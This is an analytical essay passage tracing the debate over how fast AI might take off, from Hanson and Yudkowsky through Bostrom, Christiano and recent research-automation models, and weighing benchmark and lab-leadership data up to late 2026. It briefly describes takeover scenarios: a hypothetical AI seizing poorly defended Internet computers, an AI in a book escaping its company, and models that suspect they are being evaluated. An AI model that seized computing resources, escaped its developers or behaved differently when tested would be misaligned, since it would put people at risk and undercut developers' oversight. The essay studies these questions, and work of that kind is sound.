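Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that had found a set of tools useful for improving each other. It planned to spend millions on improving them and to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools have always helped people make better tools, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his count, at most three in all of human history had been big and sustained enough to change the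 world's growth rate substantially.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood the century's most powerful invention earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have made much difference, even if the team had gained them by traveling forward in time to see modern software, because most tools also need thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders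 and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. The tools helped people write and share documents, but they didn't change the brains that designed the next tools. Suppose a developer spends a tenth of the day handling documents. An editor that cut this time to zero would make the developer only 11 per cent faster, and improving the editor further would not help. An AI that improved its own thinking would also speed up the work done in the other nine-tenths of the day.

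This explains why Engelbart's team stalled, and it makes his case weaker evidence against a seed AI than Hanson supposed. But it doesn't show that an AI would do better. An AI, too, might improve at some parts of research and get stuck on the rest, and several later models of takeoff are meant to account for this.

Hanson also listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. The gap is larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if information leaks, if firms need each other's products, or if they share standards. He thought history was encouraging, because our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry won much less completely, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own, including how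 quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. They still disagreed about how much each factor mattered, and Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

### The keyhole

Yudkowsky's main argument against a soft takeoff was a sharper version of his 1998 remark about coincidences. He argued that when a system's improvements feed back into whatever produces them, progress should either peter out or explode. An AI would pass gently through the range in between, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole", only if returns diminished at just the right rate. A reader objected that Yudkowsky couldn't claim a takeoff might last a day but not six months, because he had declined to make quantitative predictions. He replied that these were different problems. Astronomers use "keyhole" for the small region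 of space that an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth later, and they can estimate its size without knowing where the asteroid will go.

The keyhole is much wider than he suggested if the AI is improving at an ordinary pace when the feedback takes over. Under the growth equation from 1998, an AI that is improving at 50 per cent a year when it reaches the human level needs 30 years to become a thousand times as able if the exponent is 0.8, 14 years if it is 1, and two years if it is 2. To do it in two weeks with an exponent of 2, the AI would have to be improving about fifty times faster at the start.

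Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect a fast start. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its current plans would take another fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the Internet, or legally rents a great many. Ten thousand times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times faster, he wrote, but each later improvement would apply to all the new hardware. He compared the AI to a pile of uranium, which can go from subcritical to supercritical if someone just adds more. Rogers's objections to running a mind over slow links still applied to the stolen computers, though much less to rented ones in the same building.

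Salamon (2011) restated the Singularity Institute's case in more cautious terms. She argued that if people can build AI by their own efforts before 2100, then AIs that are numerous and think faster than people might quickly make one further improvement after another. She thought the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff was comparatively small, though not negligible. Hanson debated Yudkowsky in person in 2011, and when he reviewed the arguments in 2023 he still thought it very unlikely that one AI would suddenly outgrow everyone else.

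### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turned the question into a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, including the system's own effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve at its current level. The equation is true by definition, since recalcitrance is whatever value satisfies it. But it separates the two sides of the earlier debate quite well, because Yudkowsky had mostly argued about optimisation power and Hanson about recalcitrance.

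Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people supply 10 units of effort and the AI supplies as many units as it has units of intelligence. When its intelligence reaches 10, it contributes as much as the people do. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which the system's own work is the main cause of its improvement. If recalcitrance is 10 at the crossover, intelligence is rising by 2 units a year. The AI's progress from there depends on how recalcitrance changes.

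| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time for intelligence to rise from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|
| rises in proportion to intelligence | 73 years |
| stays at 10 | 17 years |
| falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | 6 years, and infinity within 7 |

All three AIs look the same on the day of the crossover, so knowing that an AI does most of the work on itself is very little help in predicting how fast it will improve. That speed depends on how recalcitrance changes with intelligence, which is essentially the question Hanson raised in 1998.

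Bostrom classed takeoffs as fast if they took minutes to days, moderate if they took months or years, and slow if they took decades or centuries. He judged a slow one improbable, a firmer view than he had taken in 2003. One of his reasons was that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might be low near the human level. For example, an AI that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the world's libraries and become far more knowledgeable without being redesigned. Developers of language models used up much of this gain early, by training their systems on a large part of the Internet before the systems could do any useful research.

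### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed defining slow and fast takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, no complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. World output was then doubling every 20 to 25 years, so even a four-year doubling would be extraordinary, requiring growth of about 19 per cent a year.

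Christiano expected a slow takeoff, but a slow takeoff by this definition is still very quick. Suppose that output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. If this pattern continued, output would become infinite in a finite time. It counts as a slow takeoff, although the one-year doubling ends only three years after the four-year doubling does. Bostrom would have called this moderate. The definition is mainly about whether a sudden jump happens, and much less about how many years the takeoff lasts.

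Advocates of a gradual takeoff had come to expect a shorter transition, which matters for reading the later literature. Hibbard and Kurzweil had allowed for a transition lasting decades. Christiano called his scenario slow, but he thought the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI would probably be years.

He also objected to the idea that people who expect a slow takeoff expect less from AI. Suppose superintelligence arrives twenty years from now in two possible worlds. In the fast-takeoff world, the economy grows by 3 per cent a year for all twenty years and ends up 1.8 times as large. In the slow-takeoff world, it grows at that rate for five years, then doubles four times, over eight, four, two and one years, and ends up more than 18 times as large. At almost any date before superintelligence arrives, AI has had a bigger effect in the slow-takeoff world.

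Christiano's basic argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will put it to work. The usual counterexample was the large difference in achievement between humans and chimpanzees. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so they were far worse at both than brains of their size could have been. AI developers work directly on useful abilities, so he did not expect them to overlook such a large gain. The outcome therefore depends on how good the best AI was a few years before the decisive one, and how widely people were using it.

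Yudkowsky replied in a long exchange with Christiano, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2021. He doubted that intermediate AI would be allowed to transform the economy, because regulation limits how fast anyone can build houses or sell new medicines. He also argued that technological progress looks smooth mostly in hindsight, when people know which quantity to graph, and that people can't reliably choose that quantity in advance.

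The first reply is a strong objection to Christiano's test but a weaker one to his view of AI. Suppose AI systems improve steadily for ten years while regulators keep them out of most industries, and then output doubles within a year. By that test, this would be a fast takeoff, although the systems' abilities never jumped. The second reply is fair, but it makes Yudkowsky's own view hard to check, since he could always say that a smooth trend was the wrong one to look at.

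Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for forecasts on which they differed and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave about an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Neither abandoned his general view during the exchange. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability, so the result is modest evidence in his favour.

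### Davidson's gap

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published an economic model called *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. He measured takeoff as the time between AI being able to readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and AI being able to do all of them. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that this would take less than three months and about a 50 per cent chance that it would take less than three years.

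These figures are easy to misuse because Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. A result of three years does not include the time AI would then take to get from human ability to superintelligence.

Davidson's model measures progress in "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The length of the takeoff depends mainly on the gap between the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks and that needed for 100 per cent. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years when the gap is a factor of 10,000 and two years when it is a factor of 100. Automation also shortens the takeoff, because each new set of automated tasks speeds up research on chips and algorithms and makes further investment worthwhile.

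The model puts a number on the gap, which Yudkowsky and Voss had argued about with Sandberg's side in general terms. The gap is wide if there is a long series of useful intermediate systems, and very narrow if somebody stumbles on a general intelligence. Nobody could measure it directly in 2023, so the probabilities depended heavily on Davidson's judgement about it.

### Explosions in software alone

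Davidson and several colleagues at the research group Forethought later concentrated on software. A laboratory can use better software almost immediately, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build. This focus brought the discussion back to Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI that improves itself on a fixed set of machines, although the systems were now trained networks.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Whether it does depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.2, doubling all the research effort ever spent on software makes the software better by 1.2 doublings. If AI does all the research, and each doubling of software quality doubles the amount of research it can do, then each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than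 the last and progress accelerates. Under the same assumptions, each doubling takes 28 per cent less time than the last if r is 1.9. If r is 0.8, each takes 19 per cent more time, and progress gradually slows.

This is the balance in Hanson's list of ideas, but by now there were data on it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. The idea had by then spread well beyond the two mailing lists. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

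The size of the acceleration depends on more than whether r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used three more parameters: the speed-up when AI first takes over the research, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much researchers get in each other's way as more are added. They guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They described the model as extremely basic and put little faith in the specific numbers. Even so, its first parameter supplies what was missing from the keyhole argument, which depended on a fast start but didn't specify how fast.

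Experiments are a possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a million new researchers with no new computers might spend most of their time waiting. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their model, the outcome depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing in research. The parameter φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new progress, and λ measures the effect of more research effort. If computing accounts for a share γ of that effort, the conditions for an explosion are as follows.

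| How easily thinking replaces computing | Condition for an explosion | With φ = 0.2, λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| easily (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so an explosion is possible |
| moderately (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.7, so there is none |
| poorly (σ below 1) | φ > 1 | 0.2, so there is none |

The numbers in the last column are invented, but they show how much depends on σ. In the bottom row, an explosion requires such strong returns that human researchers could have set one off without any AI. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data, but their results were inconclusive. The results depend in particular on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If experiments must grow, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible, but it is still possible if researchers can learn enough from small ones.

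Chan and colleagues add other obstacles, including tasks that AI can't automate, shortages of data, and training runs that can last three months or more. Long training runs are the old problem of generation time, though developers can shorten the wait by making training more efficient or by improving an existing model.

These papers also address whether one company could reach superintelligence alone. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's existing computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Hall's community of scientists could therefore work inside one firm. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback through software, chip design and chip production. A software explosion could favour whichever laboratory starts it, because the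 laboratory would need little from outside. An explosion that depends on building more chips needs a large industrial base, so countries and suppliers with factories would share in it. Hanson's argument about trade applies much better to an explosion that depends on chip production than to one in software.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky's later argument depends less on the speed of takeoff. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, because its developers can't control what it will want. In the book's illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it and pursues its plans for some time before it becomes superintelligent.

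In the book, the outcome depends on whether people can give an AI the right goals before it is powerful enough to defeat them. A slow takeoff would give them more chances to practise on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares think success with those systems wouldn't carry over reliably to one with that much power. If they are right, a soft takeoff offers much less safety than people on the lists had hoped. The length of the takeoff matters a great deal if lessons from weaker systems do carry over.

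By 2025 Yudkowsky still thought a rapid rise was dangerous, but he had changed his mind about how AI would arrive and what to do about it. He expected the dangerous system to come from a large company that had trained a neural network. He had once hurried to build a seed AI himself, but now he wanted governments to stop all such companies by international agreement.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

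Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why Good's intelligence explosion doesn't automatically follow once machines can design better machines. Progress can slow down even when AI does all the research, if good ideas run out quickly enough or some necessary input stays scarce. They therefore replace the question of whether AI improves itself with the narrower question of whether AI progress would still speed up if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing.

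The nine economists call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, through all the feedback combined, raises the rate at which algorithms improve by more than 1 per cent. This is again the exponent in the growth equation, but they break it into parts that might be measurable.

They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of AI models. They estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient adds around 6.5 points to the index. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so each gain in effort has produced an equal gain in efficiency. The loop continues only if the 6.5 points raise research effort by another factor of 2.7, or roughly 15 per cent for each point.

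Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's models then gained 16 points, and its staff reported becoming four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI that designs and develops its own successor entirely on its own, and says that this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable.

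The calculation could be well off in either direction. The staff were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. But 9 per cent is an average over a period when the tools were improving. If the return was 4 per cent for each of the first eight points and 14 per cent for each of the last eight, productivity would still have risen about fourfold, and the loop would now be very close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of them wrote that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

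An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts the computing used by that process by a factor of a thousand, the total falls from 100 units to just over 50, and further work on the same process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it looks much like the sharp jumps and bottlenecks that Yudkowsky predicted in 1998. An observer in the middle of a spurt might easily mistake it for the start of a takeoff.

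AI might also keep getting better at improving algorithms while improving much less at everything else. Finney raised this worry in 1998. Such a system would meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration but would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would probably be strongest in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check quickly.

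The hardest quantity to measure is how much each gain in AI ability adds to research. The laboratories hold most of the evidence, and they publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

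## Whether AI has advanced in jumps and whether one laboratory has pulled ahead

Outsiders can't see how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI, but they can see how well its released models score on tests. The scores since 2023 are enough to check two claims argued about on the lists: that AI would jump from weak to superhuman with little in between, and that one project would leave everyone else behind.

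### How often technologies jump

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts tried to find out how common jumps are in technology generally. The researchers collected cases that looked like jumps, found historical figures for them, and compared each new record with the previous trend. They measured the size of a jump in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 today, 100 years of progress at the old rate has happened in five years, so the machine is 95 years early.

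AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equaled more. It also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record definitely broke with it.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress in 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. These 14 came from ten events and appeared in 12 of the trends. The atomic bomb, for example, was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers deliberately chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, so 12 in 38 is more like an upper limit than an average.

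Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned the field towards neural networks. It was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the study had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

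*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how gradual progress can cause a jump. Aeroplanes steadily improved in speed and range after 1903, but this progress did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first plane to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

### The combined index

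The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used, is the best public measure of general progress in AI and draws on more than 50 tests. The research organisation Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier type of model. (An earlier estimate by Epoch, with a slightly different starting date, was 15 points.)

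The change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first of these to set a record, scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out twelve weeks earlier. A gain that size would have taken a little over a year at the old rate, so by AI Impacts' method it was a jump of about ten months. The full o1 model added another six points by December 2024.

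Ten months is far below the ten years that AI Impacts required, but that threshold is too high to be much use here. At six points a year, a model would have to gain 60 points at once to be ten years early. GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 are only 36 points apart. If OpenAI had made that entire gain overnight, the study's method would not have counted it as even a moderate jump. The index shows no overnight gain close to 36 points, which is better evidence against a jump than the absence of a ten-year discontinuity.

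AI Impacts also found that jumps tend to come with a change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of its trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The reasoning models fit this pattern on a small scale. They also resemble the history Hanson described in 1998, in which breakthroughs mainly changed how fast things grew.

A straight line on the index still means very fast progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient raises the index by 6.5 points, so a rise of 14 points a year is equivalent to an eightfold gain in efficiency every year, which is roughly exponential growth. The line has bent upwards once so far, but the runaway growth that Yudkowsky expected would make it keep bending upwards.

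The latest scores are at or above the trend. Epoch's trend line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of about 164 to 174 for a new record. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, at 167, about two points above the line for that month. The website Globaia gives a later record of 174, which would be near the top of the range. But Globaia also puts GPT-4 at 122, about four points below Epoch's figure, so the two may not use quite the same scale.

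Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so old scores shift slightly whenever it adds new tests. It also warns that developers can train models to do well on particular tests, which would make some models' scores too high. These problems matter more for comparing two models a point apart than for measuring a rise of 36 points.

Progress on other measures also sped up. In April 2026 Epoch AI checked four of them for acceleration, including METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The index and some of the other measures had a break in their trend when reasoning models arrived. According to Globaia's summary, the time horizon now doubles every four months. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so this measure became much less useful just as models began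 to complete tasks that take a person more than a day's work.

### Sharp gains on single tests

Scores on individual tests have risen much more suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.50 per cent in March 2026. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

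GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends partly on the harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and returns its moves. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The 37-point difference is more than Claude Opus 5's whole score.

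Scores in mathematics rose similarly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent a few months later. Epoch corrected the problems in June, so the scores may not be entirely comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the gain. Between the releases of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the record on the combined index rose from 153 to 162, only a point or two above the trend.

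A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose an AI passes a test only if it gets every step right, and its error rate per step halves every few months. The table gives its chance of passing each of three tests of different lengths.

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 8% | 0% | 29% |
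| 1.25% | 88% | 28% | 0% | 39% |
| 0.63% | 94% | 53% | 0% | 49% |
| 0.31% | 97% | 73% | 4% | 58% |

The average rises by 8 to 10 points in every row. The 100-step test goes from 1 per cent to 53 per cent in three rows, and someone who followed only that test would think the AI had made a breakthrough. The average is smooth because different tests rise steeply at different times. Epoch's index is a fitted scale and not a simple average, but it is smooth for much the same reason.

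This supports part of what Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021, that whether progress looks smooth depends on which quantity people graph. If a takeoff needs an AI that can carry out a long research project from start to finish, the column for 1,000 steps is a better guide than the average. An AI could be close to useless at such projects for years and then become good at them within months, while the index kept rising at its usual pace. The rise is less steep in real research than in the table's model, because researchers notice and fix many of their mistakes.

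Progress is also uneven across abilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* gives Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which came about ten weeks later. The score for interpreting charts rose from 45 to 73 per cent, while the score on a software engineering test rose less, from 56 to 70 per cent.

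Some gains on a single test may mean very little. In Anthropic's own test of how well models find known software vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos 5.2 found about 10 per cent more than the company's Opus 5.5. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in the announcement, according to which the two were roughly equal on Anthropic's other evaluations of this skill.

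The index leaves out cost, which could matter a lot in a takeoff. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more on a test of professional work than GPT-6 Astra, which was about two months old, at less than a third of the cost. The gain in score is unremarkable, but a laboratory with a fixed budget could run three times as many copies of a model that cost a third as much. Speed has also improved. In OpenAI's simulations of computer-use tasks, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes for a task that took GPT-5.6 Sol 75. These are the company's own figures for a few tests, and costs may have fallen much less on other work.

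### Which company has led

GPT-4 held the top place on the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, and they held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but many of these changes were between two models from the same company.

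Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 also list 17 leading models after GPT-4, and only nine of them came from a different company than the previous leader.

| Date | New leader | Company | Points above the previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 6.6 |
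| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 2.4 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.8 |

In the other eight changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. Going by these dates, OpenAI held the top place for about four-fifths of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, so it was less widely shared than you might think from the figure of 17.

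Several margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In an earlier version of Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5, so the last row of the table is there only because Epoch recalculated the index. Globaia's later count, which runs up to the record of 174, has 12 changes between laboratories.

The size of OpenAI's leads is more informative than how often it led, because each lead should have been bigger than the last if its progress compounded as a seed AI's was supposed to. In December 2024 o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company, and Google DeepMind overtook it in about three and a half months. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points ahead, and Anthropic overtook it in under seven weeks. The released models therefore give no sign of a compounding lead.

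The index also doesn't measure a company's share of the world's ability, and a local takeoff requires a large share. A company could lead the index by a wide margin while the rest of the world, using slightly older models, did nearly all the research. Two companies with equally good models would score the same even if one had far more chips to run them on.

### How quickly others catch up

Reasoning models are a good test of whether one company can keep a decisive insight to itself. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024 without fully publishing its method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored three points higher than o1-mini. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so anyone with enough hardware could download it. OpenAI's lead over a freely available equivalent lasted about four months.

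This was roughly the normal lag. Emberson and Edwards at Epoch estimated in May 2026 that models with open weights were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap varies by model. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, scored 152, a level a closed model had first passed seven months earlier. Kimi K3, released a month later, scored 157 and was four to five months behind. Epoch mentions some evidence that open models are among those tuned to do well on tests, so their real lag could be longer.

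The lag would protect the rest of the world only if progress stayed close to its present speed. The record rises by 14 points a year, so a four-month lag is a gap of about 5 points. If one laboratory's progress became ten times faster and its rivals still needed four months to copy each advance, the gap would be 47 points, more than the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The rivals might copy faster if they also had better AI to help them, but they would still need enough computers to train and run what they copied, which an open model doesn't provide.

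### Models that outsiders can't test

All these comparisons depend on what companies choose to release. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outsiders could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Mediasat reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 run on the same underlying model. However, only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's restrictions.

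Epoch's table lists an early preview of Claude Mythos without a score. METR tested that preview in March 2026, a month before GPT-5.5 Pro took a lead of nearly six points over the best scored model from any other company. OpenAI may therefore have been ahead only among models the public could use.

Other examples also show how much companies do before a release. About a thousand copies of Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. An earlier version of Claude, which Anthropic used only for research, had already done it in 11 days. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reported that in November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing theory, and said it had used a non-public Anthropic model.

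At the normal pace, a company that kept its best model private for six months would be about 7 points ahead of its public score. If its rivals did the same, the ranking might not change much. But if one company held back a much better model and used it to speed up its own research, public scores would badly understate its lead. A takeoff that began inside a laboratory would at first look like this, so the lack of a runaway leader among released models is only moderate evidence that no company is far ahead.

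Even testers with access may get unclear results. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspect more often than any of its other recent models that they are being evaluated. This makes it harder to infer from a test how they will behave in ordinary use.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI research by AI. It reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of it. In the same month, Anthropic said in the system card (the safety report that comes with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

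The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74 per cent, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The real effect could be smaller, since supervising Claude takes time, or larger, since Claude may do useful work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

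METR later gave a higher estimate. According to Denar's summary, METR found that Anthropic's internal models make the company's AI progress about twice as fast, though many uncertainties remain. This doesn't necessarily contradict the system card, because the doubling might have been too recent to count as sustained, or METR might have measured something different.

If Anthropic alone had doubled its speed, it would gain about 7 points on its rivals every six months. OpenAI's figures show GPT-6.2 Astra beating Fable 5.2 on several tests in November 2026, so no such gap had appeared among released models. If every leading company had doubled its speed, the record should have risen well above Epoch's trend, unless progress was also getting harder. It is too early to tell, because two months at double speed would add only about 2 points. Hanson would have expected much of the speed-up to be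 spent on harder problems, which would keep the trend steady.

Other signs of automation are less informative about speed. Moise's *Anthropic lansează Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude helps to write over 90 per cent of the code changes the company adopts, under engineers' supervision. Anthropic had put the share that Claude wrote at over 80 per cent in May. But, as with Engelbart's document tools, the effect on speed depends on how much of a researcher's day went into writing code. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement that the model has passed a threshold, and doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research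 goes.

In September 2026 Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others warned in a paper that AI development could become too fast to control. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months.

Pachocki and Clark can see unreleased models and internal data, so their concern is better evidence than a similar warning from outsiders. They also work for companies that benefit when people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful, though warning of a loss of control would be an unusual way to promote those products. The 2028 date depends on a trend continuing, and the 1998 argument was about whether such trends continue once AI does the research.

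### What a gradual approach leaves open

In the years up to 2026, AI reached human ability in different skills at different times, and companies sold useful products throughout. But people did most of the work of improving AI in those years, so this record can't show what happens once they no longer do.

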